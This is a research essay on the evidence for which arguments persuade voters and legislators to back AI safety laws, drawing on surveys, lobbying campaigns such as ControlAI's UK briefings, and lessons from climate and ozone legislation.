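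Researchers could feasibly test three arguments for AI safety policy against a control group in each party. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 65 per cent support, they would need about 1,500 people per group in each party. The total would be about 12,000 people, only slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. To balance the harms, the researchers could divide each argument's readers evenly among versions about job loss, a bioweapon and extinction. Testing whether the most persuasive argument depends on the harm would take several times as many people.

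### Agreement without priority

Many people who want AI regulated, or even expect it to end in disaster, don't treat it as a priority when they vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

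Only about 2 per cent of all voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two priorities, while a quarter thought extinction likely but did not prioritise AI. Most voters who prioritised AI therefore probably had some other reason. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to start with more familiar harms.

Voters in an early 2026 NBC News poll did not trust either party to handle AI adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026).

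How much voters care about an issue matters to a politician, as well as which side they take. Suppose a senator has 1,000 voters, of whom 700 favour a testing law and 200 oppose it. If 10 supporters and 20 opponents would switch their vote over the issue, the senator loses a net 10 votes by backing a law that 70 per cent of voters want. Persuading another 50 people to agree with the law would not help unless some of them cared enough to switch their vote. If 11 more of the existing supporters cared that much, the senator would gain a net one vote by backing the law.

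## How legislators respond to different arguments about AI risk

Legislators will sometimes give a stranger half an hour to explain a bill, which few voters would do, but they also have to think about party leaders, donors and the next election. The few experiments on legislators have measured small steps, such as clicking a link or co-sponsoring a bill. Advocates have published accounts of hundreds of meetings with legislators and their staff about catastrophic AI risk, but none of these accounts includes a control group.

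### An email to every state legislator

The largest experiment found that legislators responded equally well to economic and ethical messages. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email one of six messages, chosen at random, to each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. The control message only described the think tank and linked to its website. The others gave information about AI, either as a story or as neutral facts with a fact sheet. Some covered economic and geopolitical topics, such as competition with China. Others covered social and ethical topics, such as the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

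Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI policy, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control message, and expert information did about as well. Ethical messages worked as well as economic ones in both parties, so at this early stage Republicans didn't need arguments about growth or China to take an interest.

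The 30 per cent is a relative increase. If 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control message, 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. At that rate, and with about 1,200 legislators per message, chance alone could produce a gap of two or three percentage points between two equally good messages. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest advantage for one kind of argument.

Clicks also measure interest rather than agreement. A legislator who opposes AI rules might read about a wrongful arrest to prepare a reply, and an assistant may have done the clicking. The emails offered information and a webinar, which require much less commitment than a vote. Economic and geopolitical topics were grouped together, so the results can't show whether security arguments work better than economic ones. As in most of the experiments on voters, emails that gave different reasons for concern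 also described different harms.

The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when few legislators had heard a party line on AI. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law were significantly more likely to engage, which suggests that some of them wanted basic information. By 2026, most legislators had probably heard a lot about AI.

### What Congress picks up from the public

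Members of Congress became interested in the ethics of AI, though apparently not because of public pressure. In Schiff's study of tweets from 2017 to 2019, Congress tweeted about AI 22 per cent more than its average in weeks when public tweeting about it rose by one standard deviation. The increase was 20 per cent for tweets about innovation, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for international competition, but the results for ethics and competition could easily have been due to chance. All of these increases amounted to few tweets, since Congress as a whole averaged about seven on AI a week.

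Over the same three years, however, the share of Congress's tweets about AI that discussed ethics grew from almost none to about half, overtaking innovation. Among the public, it grew only from 5 or 6 per cent to about 8 per cent. Members of Congress must have picked up the topic from someone other than the public, perhaps journalists, researchers or advocacy groups. People who argue from moral duty might therefore persuade legislators directly even if a public campaign does little, which is more encouraging for them than the main result.

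### What makes an AI bill partisan

Legislators who share a concern about AI can still split along party lines over a bill. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), identify four possible causes: how sponsors define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which existing policy area it falls under. They surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

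In the survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than fairly easy to address. The parties differed more over what to do. While 67 per cent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, only 38 per cent of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Republican support for building up the government's own AI expertise was also about 31 points lower. That gap could make it harder to pass bills like Hawley and Blumenthal's, which would need a government department to hire people who can test frontier models.

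The laws in the case studies are narrower than a frontier AI bill, but the debates show how each trigger works.

| Law | Main subject of debate | Witnesses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Bail industry for, defence lawyers against | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | None in the House committee | Support from both parties |
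| Illinois 2021: amendment on reporting applicants' race | Bias, and the burden on small firms | Not reported | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Civil rights and consumer groups for, insurers against | Party-line vote |
| Colorado 2022: facial recognition in schools and policing | Several ethical problems, including racial bias | Six academics for, two industry witnesses against | Some Republicans voted for it |

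In Idaho, Republican sponsor Representative Chaney originally wanted to require developers to show that their software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was a racial bias problem or called it speculative. Chaney then argued that the public should at least be able to "see inside the black box". This argument won votes but led to a weaker law, in which the legislature kept public access to the data but dropped the bias requirement.

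The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, played a central role in drafting the Idaho bill. Its members lose business when courts use software to release defendants without bail. The group fits Yandle's description of a bootlegger well. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that industries threatened by AI can win Republican support for regulating it.

Privacy and transparency are moral concerns, and they attracted votes from both parties, so these cases don't show that moral arguments divide legislators in general. Legislators divided when sponsors argued from racial justice, on which the parties already had opposing positions. Security topics can also divide them. In the survey, 65 per cent of Democrats but 29 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed their benefits. For police use of AI, the figures were 51 and 18 per cent. Those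 questions were about governments using AI, so the parties may find it easier to agree on protecting the country from AI.

Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy area where a bill has the best chance. A policy subsystem is the group of officials, interest groups and ideas that forms around a subject such as insurance or policing. In Colorado, sponsors wrote the facial recognition bill to cover schools as well as the police, which helped keep the debate from becoming another party fight over crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The testimony helped turn the bill into one about government use of AI in general.

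Sponsors of a frontier AI bill could present model testing as defence policy, consumer protection or energy policy. Each choice would attract different allies and send the bill to different committees, but it would also expose the bill to the parties' existing disagreements in that area.

The evidence for the four triggers is at most suggestive. Under 2 per cent of invited offices answered the survey. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans among them, the survey could easily miss a 15-point gap between the parties. The case studies covered only laws that passed. Colorado's two bills also differed in topic, witnesses and type of rule, so nobody can tell which difference brought in the extra Republican votes.

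Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement may not last. Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans accept it to avoid a stronger one. Illinois legislators agreed on notifying job applicants but began to divide two years later over collecting data on race. The researchers think the opportunity for cooperation has been shrinking since 2022, partly because technology companies have become better at lobbying.

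### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local officials became much more supportive of regulating AI after ChatGPT came out. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
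| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The 25-point rise among Republicans is far larger than the effect of any message in the voter experiments. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other events that year. Advocates may therefore gain more from being ready when AI makes the news than from perfecting their wording beforehand.

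As in the state survey, the parties expected AI to have similar effects but disagreed more about policy. However, local officials don't vote on federal bills, and they can agree that the government should regulate AI without committing to any particular policy.

### What a short briefing can do

Briefings can persuade some legislators to support a bill publicly, at least when the bill is uncontroversial. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Grossmann (2022) interviewed the political scientist Adam Zelizer about experiments in a southern state legislature, where Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. In 2015, about 75 legislators agreed to meet him. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly chose four for each legislator. He gave them a page of research and talked through the bills for about 15 minutes.

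The briefings gained about one new co-sponsor for every 20 legislators. Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and also looked at legislators who shared an office with someone who had been briefed. The effect on these office mates was about 60 per cent as large, so the information seems to have spread between legislators.

Other experiments found that contact from voters had a larger effect. Interest groups asked voters to contact randomly chosen legislators about a smoking bill in New Hampshire and an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. This made the legislators 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. That is two or three times the effect of Zelizer's briefings, though Zelizer measured co-sponsorship rather than votes.

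If briefings gained one co-sponsor for every 20 senators, the rate in Zelizer's study of state legislators, briefing all 44 Republicans who will be in the Senate in 2027 would gain roughly two, or between three and four if colleagues followed as they did in the study. That would be close to the four Republicans needed to end debate on a bill. But Zelizer expects briefings to have much less effect on prominent, contested issues, where legislators already hear from voters and face pressure from their party. Briefings may also matter less in Congress because its members have more staff to research bills than state legislators do.

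Who gives the briefing may matter too. In 2016, a disabled veteran who led his own interest group gave some of the briefings, and they had no detectable effect. Zelizer did not attend those meetings and advises caution about the result. One possible explanation is that legislators discount information from someone who badly wants a bill to pass. If so, an AI safety group might do better to send a neutral expert.

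Legislators also learn from each other across party lines. Christian Fong, a political scientist whom Grossmann interviewed in the same episode, studied members of Congress who joined a committee mid-session. Colleagues who had often co-sponsored their bills then voted with them slightly more often on that committee's subjects. The effect was larger between parties than within them, partly because members of the same party already agreed on most votes. One well-informed Republican on a relevant committee could therefore influence several colleagues, including some Democrats.

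### Telling British lawmakers about extinction

Advocates of candour recommend telling legislators directly that AI could cause human extinction. ControlAI has run the best-documented attempt to do this. Its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they began meeting British legislators in late 2024. They emailed legislators, followed up repeatedly, explained the danger in person and asked each one to sign a public statement.

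The briefers open by showing lawmakers a 2023 statement on extinction risk and pointing out which scientists and company leaders signed it, rather than by giving their own opinion that AI could kill everyone. They then explain how developers train AI systems and why developers can't fully control the results. Most of the first 70 or so lawmakers they briefed knew little about AI beyond occasionally using a chatbot, and about one in three signed.

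García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. More than 100 lawmakers signed a statement containing the word "extinction", although parliamentary staff and MPs had warned early on that nobody would. García Martínez found that personal background, such as training in computer science or an interest in environmental problems, mattered more than party, despite expecting Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently. One lawmaker complained about learning of a huge danger without hearing what to do about it, so the briefers began suggesting next steps earlier in the conversation.

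The number of signatures grew slowly at first, then faster after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, when supporters began introducing their colleagues. García Martínez sees this as awareness spreading through Parliament. It also resembles the effect Zelizer found among office mates. This makes the campaign harder to interpret, because a lawmaker who sees 50 colleagues on a list may sign because of them as much as because of the argument.

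The statement names extinction as the harm but gives economic and security reasons for acting. It cites calls by experts and company leaders to make the risk of extinction a global priority. According to the statement, specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services, but "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It ends with a request that the government keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It doesn't mention duties to children or future generations.

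Security became even more prominent as the campaign went on. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, describes the supporters as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, wants ministers to treat it as "a national security priority". The campaign is therefore good evidence that politicians will sign a statement about extinction, but it doesn't test the moral argument.

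The wording also lets lawmakers sign without believing extinction is likely. They have to accept that experts have called the risk a priority (which is true), that superintelligent AI would compromise security, and that the government should regulate the most powerful systems. A lawmaker who expects cyberattacks but not extinction could agree with all three.

### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

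By May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories, including 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns and judged its recruitment among the fastest and cheapest. Their comparison isn't independent, though they declare the conflict of interest. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and includes some of its staff, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

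Their conclusion depends on which lawmakers are counted. ControlAI's total includes members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, while some of the other campaigns recruited only MPs. The 93 signatories at Westminster were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs. The last column below is calculated from the comparison's figures.

| Campaign and aim | All signatories | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
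| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI: binding AI regulation | 125 | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour: a climate and nature bill | 246 | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge: a referendum on the EU | 87 | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask: a climate change law | 412 | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

ControlAI recruited lawmakers overall about twice as fast as Zero Hour, but it recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and more slowly than the other two campaigns. Members of the House of Lords don't face elections, so they may have less to lose by signing something unusual.

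ControlAI had a harder start than the other campaigns. It had about three people working on Parliament and an issue that most lawmakers had never considered. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already adopted a net-zero target. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. The Big Ask had over a hundred organisations behind it, though it asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, a small commitment. ControlAI's results are impressive for an obscure issue, but they don't show that talking about extinction wins politicians over unusually fast.

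### From signatures to laws

Signing a statement commits a politician to little, so what signatories do next is a better test of their support. In March 2026, Sobel proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly reported that the amendment covered threats to people's lives, essential services or national security. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment also defined superintelligence partly by its ability to compromise national security. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, far fewer than had signed the statement.

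But more lawmakers later backed a much tougher demand. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that their letter also called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". This suggests that politicians were still willing to act after the original statement, though signing a letter is less politically risky than defying one's party in a vote.

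The government declined to support the bill, which ControlAI drafted and Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. In Britain, a campaign can win over many individual lawmakers and still fail without the support of ministers, who usually control a majority in the Commons. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Sceptics who think organised interests matter more than arguments would expect ministers to side with the companies.

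About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met ControlAI and were not already supporters signed afterwards. This rate excludes everyone who ignored the emails or refused to meet, who were probably less interested or more sceptical. If ControlAI had emailed 1,000 politicians, met 160 and persuaded 80 to sign, its success rate would be 50 per cent of meetings but only 8 per cent of the people contacted.

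No one knows how many politicians would have signed a different statement. ControlAI could have tested this by keeping the briefers and the request for regulation the same while randomly varying whether the briefers talked about extinction, job losses or attacks on infrastructure. Even that would have needed many meetings. With 140 meetings split evenly between two messages, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 24 percentage points, such as 60 per cent signing after one message and 36 per cent after the other. The campaign disproves the prediction that nobody would sign, but it can't show whether mentioning extinction gained or lost signatures.

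### Meetings with congressional staff

People who have met congressional staff also describe a friendly reception but few firm commitments. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Many staff found extinction from AI plausible and wanted to learn more, though Orpheus had expected them to treat it as science fiction. But they had dozens of other priorities and were glad to leave the problem to someone else. About a tenth of offices were considering taking a leading role on AI legislation. Orpheus counted about four staff members who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help.

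Orpheus was less direct than ControlAI, presenting the subject as "global security risks" and mentioning loss of control over AI as only one danger among several. In hindsight, Orpheus would have emphasized loss of control more. Politicians and their staff were polite to both campaigners, but this is weak evidence about either approach because they are polite to most visitors. More useful signs of interest came later, when some staff introduced Orpheus to colleagues or shared drafts of their own work.

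ControlAI has brought its more direct approach to Washington, where it reports briefing over 100 members of Congress and staff on extinction since mid-2025, again presenting it as a matter of national security. Presenting AI risk this way does seem to leave room for talking about loss of control. *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a House hearing on competition with China at which the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned about AI escaping human control. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about the danger of surprises from AI systems that automate research.

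Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Many staff members had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Green-Lowe was appealing for donations to keep the group open and so had an incentive to present its work favourably, but the account also includes less flattering details. For example, three offices accepted the group's suggested changes to their bills, but none of those bills passed.

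One of the most common questions from staff was what other groups thought of the proposal. Most offices wanted to support only bills with a good chance of passing, so they needed to know who was for and against them. Staff had asked Orpheus for draft legislation, and Green-Lowe's group had a complete model bill to show them. In April 2025 the group rewrote the bill to appeal more to Republicans, so that it relied more on private auditors and less on a government agency. This changed the bill's substance and addressed the objection to bigger government that Jacobson and colleagues had found among Republican state legislators.

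## Climate laws: which cross-party coalitions lasted

Some climate and ozone laws are old enough to show whether support from both parties lasted. The first three laws in this table passed with that support, and the fourth passed with votes from only one party.

| Law | Main arguments | Vote | What the law does | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Benefits far exceed costs | US Senate 83–0 | Makes countries cut chemicals that destroy ozone | In force, and much stricter |
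| US acid rain programme, 1990 | Cleaner air at the lowest cost | House 401–25, Senate 89–10 | Caps sulphur emissions and lets power plants trade permits | Emissions fell, but the permit market collapsed |
| UK Climate Change Act, 2008 | Duty to act; waiting costs more | Commons 463–3 | Makes ministers set and meet limits on emissions | In force, but the Conservatives have promised to repeal it |
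| US Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Jobs, factories and lower bills | House 220–207, Senate 51–50, no Republicans in favour | Gives tax credits for clean energy | Republicans cut many of the credits in 2025 |

### Ozone: benefits a hundred times the costs

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. President Ronald Reagan supported the treaty despite opposition from more conservative advisers. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a cost-benefit analysis by Reagan's economists helped decide the debate in the treaty's favor.

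The May 1987 analysis considered a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 per cent cut. It estimated benefits of about $1.3 trillion and costs of no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Even if opponents had cut the benefit estimate by nine-tenths, the treaty's benefits would still have been about ten times its costs.

A further 30 per cent cut had a much lower ratio, so the economists expected another scientific and economic review before it took effect. The treaty ended up with a similar design, in which the second cut would come in the late 1990s unless a large majority of countries voted against it.

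DeCanio (2003), who had worked for Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, also concludes in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that economic arguments played a significant role. But Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, told the Senate that the treaty imposed substantial short-term costs to prevent "speculative future dangers". The economists could estimate the monetary value of preventing those dangers because scientists had a theory linking CFC emissions to ozone loss and skin cancer, even though much of the evidence came later.

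Industry also made agreement easier, though the timing does not fit well with the usual explanation that companies supported the treaty because they had substitutes to sell. American producers had accepted some international limits by 1986, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them and not their foreign competitors. But in March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that month. Three weeks after the refusal, and after a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

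Substitutes therefore explain the treaty's later success better than they explain the Senate vote. Once companies had invested in substitutes, they had little reason to defend CFCs. The US government says the treaty has had support from both parties and most of American industry for thirty years.

In 2016, countries adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the climate-warming gases that had replaced CFCs. Major American companies in the affected sectors endorsed it, according to *Montreal protocol 1987*, an official American summary. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. No Republican had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act six weeks earlier.

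The same senators voted on the amendment and the Inflation Reduction Act, so Republicans were not rejecting everything to do with climate. The amendment would help American companies sell newer chemicals abroad, and it had none of the Act's tax rises or hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. This comparison can't separate the effect of industry support from that of cost, but it suggests that the two together mattered more than whether senators associated the subject with Democrats.

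### Acid rain: a strict limit and a cheap way to meet it

Coal-fired power plants in the American Midwest released sulphur dioxide that fell as acid rain on lakes and forests in the Northeast and Canada. Bills to cut these emissions failed throughout the 1980s. Then a group of economists and environmentalists, supported by the Democratic senator Timothy Wirth and the Republican senator John Heinz, promoted a different method. The government would cap total emissions, issue permits that added up to the cap, and let power plants trade them.

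Suppose two plants must cut their emissions by a total of 20,000 tons. The first can do it for $200 a ton and the second for $600. If each has to cut 10,000 tons, the total cost is $8 million. If they can trade permits, the first plant makes the whole cut for $4 million, half as much, and sells its spare permits to the second.

Permit trading let supporters offer environmentalists a strict cap and businesses a choice of how to meet it. Congress gave away most of the permits, and sponsors could win over reluctant members by giving extra ones to power plants in their states. Some environmentalists objected on moral grounds that permits were licences to pollute, but the law passed anyway. The law is a good example of the bargaining over amounts that advocates of economic arguments have in mind.

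But Congress and the White House also had new leaders. In January 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, which suffered from acid rain, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as the Senate's Democratic majority leader. That month George H. W. Bush, who had promised to be an environmental president, succeeded Reagan, who had resisted acid rain controls. These leaders might have passed a clumsier law without tradable permits, and the permits might not have been enough to win over their predecessors.

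In *The SO₂ Allowance Trading System* (2013), the economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins report that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25 per cent. Railway deregulation happened to help, by making it cheaper to transport low-sulphur coal from the West. Permits became almost worthless after court rulings and new regulations restricted trading between states, but stricter rules kept emissions low.

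Republican support for tradable permits did not last either. In 2009, a bill to create them for carbon dioxide won only eight Republican votes in the House, and the Senate never voted on it. Opponents called it "cap and tax". Less than twenty years earlier, a Republican president had signed the country's best-known tradable-permit law, which limited sulphur, but that did not keep Republicans behind the policy once party leaders turned against it. Cost also mattered, since a limit on carbon would have affected far more of the economy than the one on sulphur.

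### Britain: parties competing to be greener

Competition between party leaders explains the British Act better than any single argument does. In *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, Carter and Childs use interviews and internal documents to describe the campaign behind the Act. Childs worked on the campaign, so the account may be generous to it. In 2005, the environmental group Friends of the Earth drafted a bill requiring the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions every year. A Labour, a Conservative and a Liberal Democrat MP introduced it together.

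The draft did not say how ministers should cut emissions. Friends of the Earth also avoided rejecting nuclear power, which would have started a row and distracted from the bill. MPs who would have fought over reactors or wind farms could therefore support the same target. This made agreement much easier but postponed the argument over who would pay.

The campaign combined moral and economic arguments. Faith groups, development charities and trade unions joined a wider coalition for climate action, while some energy companies asked for yearly targets so they could invest with more confidence. About 200 postcards from constituents seemed enough to persuade an MP to sign a parliamentary motion supporting the bill.

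Labour ministers still resisted. The Conservatives had been out of power for almost a decade, and their new leader, David Cameron, wanted to show that the party had changed. The Energy Institute says Friends of the Earth decided to win over the Conservatives first. On 1 September 2006, Cameron publicly backed a climate bill. The environment secretary, David Miliband, said privately that Labour could not be the only party against the idea, and within six weeks he announced legislation.

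The best-known economic argument for the Act came after that announcement, on 30 October, when the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the government. He estimated that climate change could cost between 5 and 20 per cent of global output, while action to limit it would cost about 1 per cent. Ministers may have known the findings in advance, but the review's publication can't explain why Labour changed its mind. The review did help justify the bill, and the official notes to the *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008) cite it.

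Moral campaigners helped the bill pass and also helped strengthen it. They kept up the pressure for two more years, and the government raised its 2050 target from a 60 per cent cut in emissions to 80 per cent and included aviation and shipping. But it rejected yearly targets and chose five-year limits called carbon budgets instead. Cameron wanted independent experts to set the targets, but the final Act only lets them advise.

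The UK's Climate Change Act puts its duties on ministers and lets them decide what companies and households must do. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) notes that these duties are still enforceable. The High Court ruled two Conservative government plans unlawful, in 2022 and 2024, because they did not adequately explain how the country would meet its targets.

### How the British agreement ended

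Conservative leaders supported the Act for about fifteen years. In 2019, Theresa May's government tightened the target for 2050 to net zero, meaning the country must remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. Parliament seems to have approved the next carbon budget in 2021 without a contested vote, since VoteClimate's *Climate-Related Parliamentary Votes* lists none.

In October 2025, the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues on economic grounds that the law is "making people poorer", raising energy bills and "deindustrialising Britain". It promises to put cheap energy first.

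Official estimates of the law's cost had been falling for years. In 2019, the government's climate advisers expected net zero to require investment of 1 to 2 per cent of GDP. In 2025, they put the net cost at about 0.2 per cent. Jim Watson, an energy researcher at University College London, told Carbon Brief that high gas prices were the main reason for high bills. But voters see their bills rather than the advisers' estimates, so a law with a sound economic case can still lose support when people blame it for a cost with another cause.

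In 2006, the Conservatives were competing with Labour for moderate voters who liked environmental policies. By 2025, they also had a rival to their right, Reform UK, which wanted to abandon net zero and was leading in the polls. Claire Coutinho, the Conservative energy spokesperson, compared the Act to 1970s central planning. Eighteen months earlier, as energy secretary, she had written of the government's "unwavering commitment" to the targets.

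In June 2026, the Commons voted on the carbon budget for 2038 to 2042, which requires a cut of about 87 per cent from 1990 levels. According to Westminster Brief (2026), the minister Katie White, who opened the debate, argued that staying on course would be better for growth, national security, public health and prosperity. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that the motion passed by 329 votes to 93, and that all 85 Conservatives who took part voted against it. British parties usually tell their MPs how to vote, so those 85 votes reflect one decision by the party leadership. But earlier Conservative leaders had made the same arguments as White.

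The Act is still in force. The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose a repeal bill on 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). A private member's bill for the same purpose (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill*, 2026) has almost no chance of passing under a Labour government. The prime minister has said he is "determined" to meet the 2050 net zero target (Dennis, *Andy Burnham reaffirms commitment to 2050 net zero target*, 2026).

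But pressure on the government is growing. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham affirms climate commitments*, reports that energy prices were about to reach a three-year high and that Burnham faced demands over oil and gas drilling in the North Sea. In November, Paul (2026), in *Cop out?*, wrote that the cost of living had pushed environmental issues aside for voters and many politicians.

The next general election, due by 2029, is the main threat to the Act. A new government would have to pass a repeal through both houses of Parliament. It could also face legal challenges. The barrister Estelle Dehon told Carbon Brief that repeal without similar commitments would break international law. A government with a large majority could probably still repeal the Act.

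American politicians also seem to have driven divisions over climate, not just reflected them. American University's *Dana Fisher, Up and Down With… Polarisation?* summarises a study of debates in Congress and the media in four swing states from 2013 to 2017. Polarisation rose and fell, mostly with domestic political events such as elections and policy battles, and often as different people joined the debate. If voters' fixed beliefs had been the main cause, it should have grown more steadily. Leaders might therefore be able to reduce divisions too.

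### The Inflation Reduction Act: do local jobs protect a law?

The Inflation Reduction Act tested whether a law can win supporters after it passes. Democrats passed it alone through budget reconciliation. It offered tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars, home improvements and factories making clean-energy equipment. Most of the new factory investment, about 80 per cent by some counts, went to districts with Republican representatives. If policy feedback works through local jobs, those Republicans should have protected the credits.

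At first, some Republicans defended the credits. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal them prematurely. They wrote that the credits had created jobs in many of their districts, and that ending them would waste public money on half-finished projects. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed another letter, this time stressing American energy dominance and the risk of higher bills. Four Republican senators followed in April. In each case, Republicans were making economic and security arguments to other Republicans about investments that voters could see.

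In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a large bill that combined cuts to the credits with an extension of Trump's tax cuts. Any one of the Republicans who had signed a letter and then voted for the bill could have defeated it by switching sides, although party leaders might then have found another vote. Some of these Republicans later asked the Senate to soften the cuts to the credits.

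The Senate softened them a little, giving wind and solar developers a year to start construction and still qualify, instead of the House version's 60 days. It then passed the bill by 51 votes to 50. In July, only two House Republicans opposed the final version, so at least 19 of the 21 who had signed the March letter voted for it.

The final law ended the credit for electric cars in September 2025 and the credits for home solar panels and insulation at the end of that year. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects generally had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, carbon capture and geothermal energy lasted much longer, and Congress extended the one for biofuels.

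Local benefits therefore gave the law only a little protection. The credits that survived best helped industries with long-standing Republican allies, such as nuclear companies, oil companies that capture carbon, and farmers who grow crops for fuel. Developers who had already started building could also keep their credits. This supports Patashnik's point that investments are hard to reverse, but it also suggests that Congress can protect existing investments while ending the policy for everyone else.

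In 2023, House Republicans passed a bill to repeal most of the credits, but it had no chance of becoming law. The 2025 cuts were milder, perhaps because factories and letters had made a difference, or perhaps because it is easier to vote for a harsh bill that will never take effect.

Republicans wanted other things more than they wanted the credits. Cutting the credits saved about half a trillion dollars over ten years, which helped pay for the tax cuts, and Trump had attacked the credits for years. A representative who voted no to save a local battery factory would have been voting against the president's main bill. In a vote on the credits alone, the letter-writers might have supported them.

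### Wording and messengers

In all four cases, costs, companies and leaders changed along with the arguments, so only experiments can isolate the effect of wording. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read an argument for climate policy based on lower climate risk, innovation and green jobs, stronger communities, or better health. The researchers then measured participants' support for government policy and their willingness to act personally and to be active environmental citizens.

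The reasons made no consistent difference to support for climate policy, either overall or among people sceptical of climate change. In the first experiment, sceptics who read some of the alternative arguments seemed to support policy less, though this could have been chance. Each group probably had 200 to 300 people, so the experiments could have missed effects smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they make it unlikely that talking about green jobs instead of climate risk greatly increases support.

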